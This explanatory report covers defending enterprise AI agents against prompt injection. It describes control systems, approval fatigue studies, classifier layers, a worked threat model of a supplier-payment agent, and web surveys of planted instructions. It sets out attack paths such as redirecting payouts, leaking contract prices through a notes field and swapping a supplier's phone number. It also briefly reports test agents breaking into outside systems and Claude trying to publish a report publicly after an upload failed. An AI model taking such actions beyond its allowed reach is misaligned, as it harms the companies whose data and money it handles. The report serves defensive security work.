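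These findings describe default behavior, and developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. He did not test live services, so Stripe's servers might apply checks that the public code doesn't show.

His own control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call to tool *t* only if

t ∈ T, and xₖ ∈ Aₖ for every restricted argument k, and 0 ≤ amount ≤ limit

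*T* is the set of tools the policy covers, and *Aₖ* lists the permitted values for an argument such as the destination account. The limit applies to tools that move money. Some tools also need a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate rejects anything that fails a check or causes an error. The lists have to come from people or systems that the model cannot influence; otherwise, an attacker could use planted text to add their own account to the list.

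In the main demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic supplied a fixed model output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain made the change on a simulated payments system, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate worked. He then let a model attack ScopeGate 40 times, telling the model why each call had failed. This produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a simulated payments agent, two models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

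An earlier version of ScopeGate failed one of these tests. Its spending limit let through "NaN", a value that programs use for results that are not numbers, because a comparison with NaN is never true. This is an ordinary programming mistake, and Mellafe Zuvic could correct it permanently. The evidence that ScopeGate does not block legitimate work is more limited, since he tested only ten harmless calls.

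ScopeGate's published procedure compares values with a list but does not check who made the request. A company whose agent serves many employees would need a separate list for each employee, or a database that applies each employee's permissions. The right list can also be hard to write. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The list may permit the supplier and the price, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

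### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a computer system applies central rules that individual users and programs cannot change, instead of letting each file's owner decide who else can open it, as many systems do. SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, adapts this approach to AI agents. A developer labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trusted or private. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths.

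One rule blocks any path of the form

A → … → B

where *A* returns unfiltered text from outside and *B* makes a change of moderate or high sensitivity. Other agents can come between them, so the rule also covers an agent that reads planted text and passes the request to a more powerful one. In the smart home with the malicious search agent, SEAgent traced the request from that agent through the lock agent to the tool that opens the door, and blocked it.

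ScopeGate checks the values in a call, whereas SEAgent's main rules check what the agent read beforehand. A payment to an approved supplier would pass ScopeGate even if a stranger's email had prompted it, but SEAgent could stop it. If the request came directly from a dishonest employee, SEAgent would find no suspicious path, but ScopeGate could still reject the account number. When no rule applies, ScopeGate blocks the call and SEAgent allows it, so a tool that a developer forgets to mention is safer under ScopeGate.

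On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues got the same result on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. But they tested with labels they had checked by hand and rules they had written for these kinds of attack, so a company that labels carelessly should expect worse results.

The researchers measured SEAgent's effect on legitimate work on a different benchmark, API-Bank. Its accuracy was close to the undefended agent's, and it blocked only two legitimate tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. API-Bank is a weak test of how much legitimate work SEAgent would block at companies whose agents often have to act on emails and tickets from outside. A rule that blocks every change after an agent reads unfiltered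 text would have stopped the attack on ServiceNow's agents if tickets were labeled unfiltered, but it would also have stopped many ordinary ticket updates.

Ji and colleagues suggest relabelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid the false alarms, even though strangers can edit it. SEAgent can also ask the user instead of blocking, and the user can choose to allow the same path permanently. This makes the system easier to use, but one careless click can remove a protection that was supposed to be mandatory.

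### When a person has to approve the action

CaMeL, SEAgent and the Rule of Two all rely on human approval for actions that a fixed rule cannot decide. An approver needs enough information to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. In the ServiceNow ticket attack, an administrator who saw only "update ticket" would have had little reason to object. The request also has to reach the right person, which ServiceNow failed to ensure when an attacker could answer as the administrator.

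Approval also has to come before the harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts a message. A person who checks the message before it goes out can stop it, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them another way.

People pay less attention to permission requests when the requests are frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

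The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have paid less attention than usual. Anthropic was also using the study to support a product change that replaces most requests with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes stayed the same. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, which is further evidence of fatigue.

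Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may often dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but the rate suggests that people read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth command they are asked to approve. Companies could therefore require approval for only a few consequential actions and use fixed rules for the rest.

### Filters and training as additional layers

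A rule cannot stop a harmful action that the agent's normal work requires it to permit. An assistant that may email suppliers can send the wrong document to a supplier, and software that checks only the address will let it. Training and filters can make this less likely. The chance that planted text causes harm is

P(harm) = P(M) × P(F | M) × P(R | M, F)

where *M* means that the model follows the text, *F* that the filters miss it, and *R* that the fixed rules allow the resulting action. If the rules forbid the action and work correctly, the last term is zero and the others don't matter. If the rules have to allow it, only training and filters remain. A company cannot find the overall chance by multiplying separate test results, because text that deceives the model may also deceive a filter built on a similar model.

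Anthropic's auto mode combines several such layers. One check scans incoming text for signs of injection and warns the model, and a classifier reviews each action before it runs. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that the classifier missed 11%.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that used planted text in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. With the additional safeguards off, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models' own resistance accounted for most of the result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automated review of its actions reduced the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The attacks were designed to target an older Claude model, so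 these figures do not measure how well the safeguards would withstand attacks adapted to them. Such adapted attacks have defeated most published filters.

Filters can also catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule about. In one case at Anthropic that involved no attacker, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

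OpenAI advises companies never to rely on such checks alone for effects that must not happen automatically, and Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's setup instructions tell it to, because installing packages is a normal part of the work. The attack on Cline's bot also used a package installation. Willison recommends running agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

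## How a company assesses a deployment

A company deciding whether to switch on an agent needs to know what that agent could do inside its own systems. It can work this out in six steps:

1. List everyone who can put text in front of the agent.
2. Identify whose permissions the agent uses.
3. Map its reach, including what it can affect through other systems.
4. Test the harmful paths on that map.
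5. Check how quickly staff would notice misuse and cut off access.
6. Decide who accepts the risk that remains.

Much of this follows from David C's advice for the NCSC. Mapping comes before testing because testers without a map try only the attacks they happen to think of.

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to handle routine correspondence with its 300 suppliers. The agent reads the mailbox that suppliers write to, opens contracts, reads and changes payment records, and sends email. Each payment record contains the supplier's bank account and contact details, the amount owed, and a field for notes.

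### Who can write to the agent, and whose permissions it uses

Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can email the agent. Accepting email only from known suppliers would help, but a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Suppliers also write much of the material in the manufacturer's own systems. A contract in the company's file store may contain clauses drafted by a supplier's lawyer, and employees may have pasted a supplier's email into the notes field. The list therefore has to show who wrote each piece of text, not just which system stores it.

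The list should also include employees who chat with the agent, since they could manipulate it directly, and the agent's long-term memory, if it has one. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which text planted in its memory influenced its answers weeks later.

Emails arrive at all hours, and often no user is present whose permissions the agent could use, so the manufacturer gives the agent a service identity that lets it open every contract and payment record.

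The company could instead have software limit each session to the records of the supplier whose email the agent is reading. This follows David C's recommended rule about dropping privileges. A packaging supplier that manipulated the agent could then get it to open no contract but the supplier's own. But the software would have to identify the sender correctly, and the agent could no longer compare suppliers' offers. Suppose the manufacturer wants those comparisons and keeps the broad access.

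### Three direct paths to harm

David C advises companies to assume that, when a model can call tools, a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to those tools. The manufacturer can therefore ask what a hostile supplier would do with the agent's tools, without having to predict which wording would deceive the model. Three answers to that question are easy to find.

| Path | What the agent does | Result | What blocks it |
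|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing contracts | Opens a contract and emails it outside | A bidder learns a rival's prices | Email to internal recipients only |
| Disclosing payment records | Reads payment records and emails them outside | A stranger learns suppliers' bank details and what they are owed | Email to internal recipients only |
| Changing a payment record | Replaces a supplier's bank account | The next payment goes to the attacker | An independent check of the new account |

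The manufacturer can close the first two paths with one rule in the software that sends the agent's email. The agent then cannot reply to suppliers, so it has to leave drafts for an employee to send. The employee has to read each draft before sending it, because otherwise she could send the data out of the company herself.

The email rule does not protect against the third path, because the attacker does not need a reply. The attacker may not even need prompt injection, because real suppliers also send messages saying they have changed banks, and updating the record is part of the agent's job.

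A list of approved accounts cannot verify the change either, because a new account won't be on it. Someone has to confirm the change through a source that neither the email nor the agent controls. For example, a finance employee could telephone the supplier. This safeguard can fail if the employee relies on the agent's summary, because the check is then not independent. In a case Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker poisons the memory an agent relies on, the agent tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has met the company's policy, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment.

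### Indirect paths

The next question is what happens to anything the agent writes. Let *W* be everything the agent can write or change, and *Rⱼ* everything that another program or person *j* reads. An attacker who steers the agent may be able to influence *j* if the two overlap:

W ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅

At Cline, the shared cache was in this overlap. A company can look for overlaps in its configuration without running the model, then repeat the search for whatever *j* can write. This could take a very long time in a large company, so it is quicker to start from the worst outcomes, such as money or contracts leaving the company, and work backwards through the systems that could cause them.

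Suppose the manufacturer's accounting software emails each supplier a payment notice that includes the notes field from that supplier's record. A steered agent could copy a rival's contract prices into the notes on the attacker's record, and the accounting software would email them to the attacker without the agent sending any email itself. The attacker in the ServiceNow demonstration got data out in a similar way, by having it added to a ticket he could already read.

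Internal email can also leak data. A shared mailbox may forward everything to an outside accountant. A message to an employee may leak data when her email program loads an image, as Copilot's answers did in EchoLeak. Another agent may read the message and treat it as a colleague's request, even though the request originally came from a supplier.

An attacker could also get around the telephone check. Because the agent can change contact details, the attacker could have it replace the supplier's phone number first and the bank account a week later. The finance employee would then call the number on file and reach the attacker. Meta's recovery system had much the same flaw when it sent a link to an address that the person requesting recovery had supplied.

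Each of these paths is fairly easy to block once someone has found it. The manufacturer can stop the agent from changing notes and contact details, restrict it to plain-text messages, and limit its internal recipients to people and mailboxes that don't forward automatically. The employee who calls suppliers can use numbers that were recorded when the contracts were signed and are kept in a file the agent cannot edit.

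### Testing the paths

A company should first test the tools directly, without the model. An engineer calls the email tool with an outside address and the payment tool with an unconfirmed account, and both calls should fail.

The company can then test the whole system on a copy with invented records, planting malicious instructions in emails, contracts and notes. Testers need to check what the accounting software sends and which accounts the next payment run would use, as well as the agent's replies. They should also record whether a software rule or the model's refusal stopped each attack, because the model may not refuse the next time, especially after an update. Payments should therefore go through a check even if very few attacks succeed in testing.

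Software can generate many of the attacks. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only a basic description of the agent, so a company can use it to test an agent it has bought without seeing the code. They divided the risks into seven areas and generated 120 scenarios for each, mostly conversations of several turns. They tried these on two AI agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, running each on four models.

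Researchers at Enkrypt AI report a privacy risk of 65% for multi-agent configurations. A language model judged each conversation against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, and the score is based on the share of criteria the agent violated, with extra weight for findings that a person confirmed. It is therefore not the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The researchers also replaced scenarios that failed to produce any worrying response from a baseline agent, which tends to raise the scores. They had a commercial reason to show that agents need testing, because Enkrypt AI is an AI security company.

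The method is better for finding ideas for attacks than for deciding whether a deployment is safe. It treats the agent as a black box and judges only its responses, so it could miss a leak of contract prices in a payment notice sent an hour later.

Staff can learn how such attacks work by practising on FinBot, a simulated financial services application with several agents and working tools. It comes from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), part of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The manufacturer still has to test its own connections after these exercises.

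### Noticing misuse and cutting off access

David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. He points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed calls can reveal an attempt early. If the manufacturer's software rejects an outside address at two in the morning, that rejection should alert someone.

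Each log entry should also identify the email the agent was handling. Opening a steel supplier's contract is normal for this agent, but it looks odd right after an email from a packaging supplier. The logs will contain contract terms and bank details, so they need their own protection. The agent should not be able to edit them.

The company should rehearse cutting off the agent's access before an incident requires it. Staff switch off the agent, revoke its credentials for the mailbox and the payment system, and then try those credentials to confirm they fail. Cline skipped that last check and left a token active. Staff should also be able to list every record the agent has changed since a given date and restore the old values.

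For the payment path, all this helps only if

time to notice + time to stop the payment < time until the money leaves.

If the company pays suppliers every night but reviews alerts only on Mondays, it will usually catch a fraudulent payment too late to stop it. It could hold the first payment to any new account for five days, which would give staff time to act on an alert and the real supplier time to complain. Five days would not be enough for a company that notices problems as slowly as METR, which took three weeks, or Meta, which took 44 days by its own dates. Detection helps less with the contracts, because the company cannot undo the disclosure once a rival has seen its prices.

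### What the published lists and guidance contribute

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any product built on a language model. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The manufacturer's staff can use the list to find problems they overlooked while mapping. For instance, the entry on hidden context exposure advises developers to assume that users can discover a model's instructions, so those instructions should not include the payment system's password.

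OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications deals more closely with AI systems that take actions. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors, and its expert review board included people from the US standards institute NIST and the UK's Alan Turing Institute. It separates much of what the LLM list groups under excessive agency into distinct risks, including tool misuse and identity abuse. Other entries cover poisoned memory, failures that spread from one agent to another, and people who trust an agent too readily. These entries match the procurement agent's indirect paths better than the broader LLM list does.

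MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. ATLAS is more useful than the OWASP lists to the people who plan the tests and write the alerts, because it is organised by what an attacker does rather than by type of risk. OWASP has linked its ten LLM risks to entries in nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, so a company can look up the techniques behind each risk.

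Government guidance also covers how to introduce an agent. David C links his advice to a European technical standard, ETSI TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The NCSC also co-wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in May 2026. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, says the guidance recommends building in controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the agencies as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Reversibility is a useful test for the manufacturer because it can undo a change to a record but often can't undo a completed payment.

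NIST's work has been more preparatory. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NIST launched an initiative to develop standards for agents, covering identity, security and how agents work together. The law firm Pillsbury noted that NIST was taking comments and holding listening sessions that spring. NIST had also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adds considerations about AI to its general Cybersecurity Framework and ranks them by priority. Last Week in AI lists the draft's three areas as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first applies directly to the procurement agent. The profile mainly suits a company that already organises its security around NIST's framework and wants to include agents in the same reviews.

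These documents help a company ask better questions, but someone who knows the accounting software has to answer them, because a company can't learn from a general list that the notes field ends up in the payment notices.

### How OWASP used incident data, and why excessive agency rose

OWASP's earlier LLM lists relied on the judgment of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, published in August, the project also used a record of what had gone wrong. The security company ReversingLabs describes the method in an article on the list. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers found enough detail to categorise 6,639, or about 86%. The vote still counted for three-quarters of the result. In simplified form,

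score = ¾ V + ¼ I

where *V* reflects the vote and *I* the incident record. OWASP's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of imperfect data could not overturn the practitioners' collective judgment.

This weighting matters most for prompt injection, which kept first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says the incident count is low because companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried.

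The way people record incidents could lower the count further. A victim may notice a data leak but never learn that planted text caused it. An attack can also fit several categories. For example, someone could reasonably file EchoLeak under information disclosure and the Cline incident under supply chain. Vulnerability records can't be used to count attacks either, because they show that someone found a flaw, whether or not anyone exploited it.

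Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 ranking to third. OWASP attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the procurement agent could have all three. It would have excessive functionality if it could change payment records but only needed to read them, excessive permissions if it could open contracts it never uses, and excessive autonomy if a new bank account took effect without being verified.

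The most likely reason for the rise is that companies now deploy different products. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP created the list, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm. A model with too much freedom can do more damage in such a system. The incident record seems to have supported the practitioners' view, and Michael Bargury says in comments published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that the two match most clearly on excessive agency. His company, Zenity, sells security for agents, so he benefits from this conclusion. Rankings are also relative, so a risk can climb because others have become less pressing.

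Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to the ranking. He argues that a system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent produces it afresh each time. He prefers fast feedback to more approval gates. Feedback is valuable when mistakes can be reversed, but it comes too late once a payment has left the bank. The check on a new account also doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour, because it applies to what the agent requests, however the agent arrived at the request.

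OWASP has commercial ties to companies that gain when customers worry about agents. Its new sponsors in September 2026 were F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, and employees of security vendors contribute to its lists. But the list's main advice is to limit what a manipulated model can do, which often means removing a permission rather than buying a product.

### What a severity score leaves out

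A product the company uses may also have a known flaw with a CVSS score. The published score is normally a base score, which rates the flaw under general assumptions, not in a particular customer's systems. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 was the same whether a company's employees could open only a few files or almost all of them. A flaw that let a stranger read whatever a procurement agent can read would get the same score whether the agent handled product catalogues or bank details.

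CVSS has optional environmental measures that let a company adjust the score to its own needs, for example by giving more weight to confidentiality. They are worth using, but they still rate one flaw at a time, so they would not show that the notes field feeds the payment notices.

A severity score leaves out likelihood and may not reflect the current danger. Microsoft, for example, had already repaired EchoLeak when it published the flaw's score. A deployment can also be dangerous without containing a flaw that would receive a score. ServiceNow's agents behaved as intended in the ticket attack. Similarly, if the procurement agent updates a bank account because a fraudster asked it to, all its software may be working as designed.

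OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI that extends the current version of CVSS. AI Era's *OWASP* dates version 0.8 to March 2026. A better formula may describe agents more accurately, but the company using it will still have to supply facts about its own tools and data.

### How likely an attack is

The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes quarterly round-ups of incidents, which are useful for learning how attacks happen. It describes its report for the first quarter of 2026 as "not designed to be an exhaustive report" and the next two reports as covering selected cases, so a company cannot tell from the number of entries whether attacks are becoming more common.

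The entries also cover incidents other than outsiders steering agents. SC Media's summary of the third-quarter report, which it produced with OWASP, highlights three incidents. In two, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems without an outsider steering them. In the third, a wave of malware spread through software packages. All three are good reasons to restrict an agent's access, but they provide little evidence of how often a supplier might try to manipulate one.

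In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted planted instructions on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, they had 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches on two other services brought the total to 15,387, but those searches looked specifically for planted instructions, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common such instructions are.

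Most of these instructions were unrelated to stealing data. Website operators had placed about 81% of those in Common Crawl, while comments and other user contributions accounted for less than 2%. The most common kind was an instruction to return random numbers. Across the full collection, roughly 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation.

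Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models given plain text complied up to 8% of the time. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. Summarising involves no tools, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes another search of Common Crawl, by the company's security staff. They matched known phrases, had Gemini classify the results and then checked them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data or deleting files. These malicious instructions were mostly crude. They increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the counts,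 so the increase could represent a few pages or thousands.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint took templates shared between websites as a sign of organised tooling, although neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases, but this may also be because site owners who want to keep AI systems out copy text from one another.

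These searches looked for listed phrases, so they would have missed an injection written like an ordinary business email. They also covered public web pages, not private mailboxes. A fraudster who emails the manufacturer has chosen a company that pays suppliers, rather than planting text for any agent that happens to read it. The web figures could therefore be far too low for the procurement agent's mailbox, and there is no reliable way to adjust them.

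Surveys of readiness measure how confident companies are, not how likely an attack is. In Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. The article doesn't give the number of organisations or the wording of the question. "Prepared" might mean that a company had tested its controls or only that it had written a policy. Cisco sells security products, so a low figure suits its business.

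### Who accepts the remaining risk

The manufacturer therefore has to decide without a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is. But it knows how much harm an attack through each path could cause, and which paths depend on the model refusing the attacker's requests. Where the harm would be large and hard to reverse, it should assume that someone will eventually attempt the attack.

David C writes that the risk's owner needs to understand that prompt injection will remain and that no product can remove it. The owner should be someone who would answer for the loss and has the authority to refuse the deployment. This is probably the finance director for payments and the head of procurement for contracts. The developers and the agent's supplier can explain the risk, but they would not bear most of the loss and should not accept the risk for the company.

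These managers should sign a statement of specific risks, such as that the agent may send the wrong contract to a colleague, or that a supplier's email could distort its summary of an offer. "The agent carries some risk of prompt injection" is too vague for them to judge. The approval should lapse when the company adds a tool, changes the model or connects another system to the payment records, since any of these changes can create a new path for an attack.

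The finance director might reasonably refuse to let the agent change bank accounts at all. With 300 suppliers, such changes are probably rare enough for an employee to handle, and the agent could still find the relevant email and prepare the form. Each change would take a few minutes longer, but this would remove the direct attack path that could lose the manufacturer the most money.
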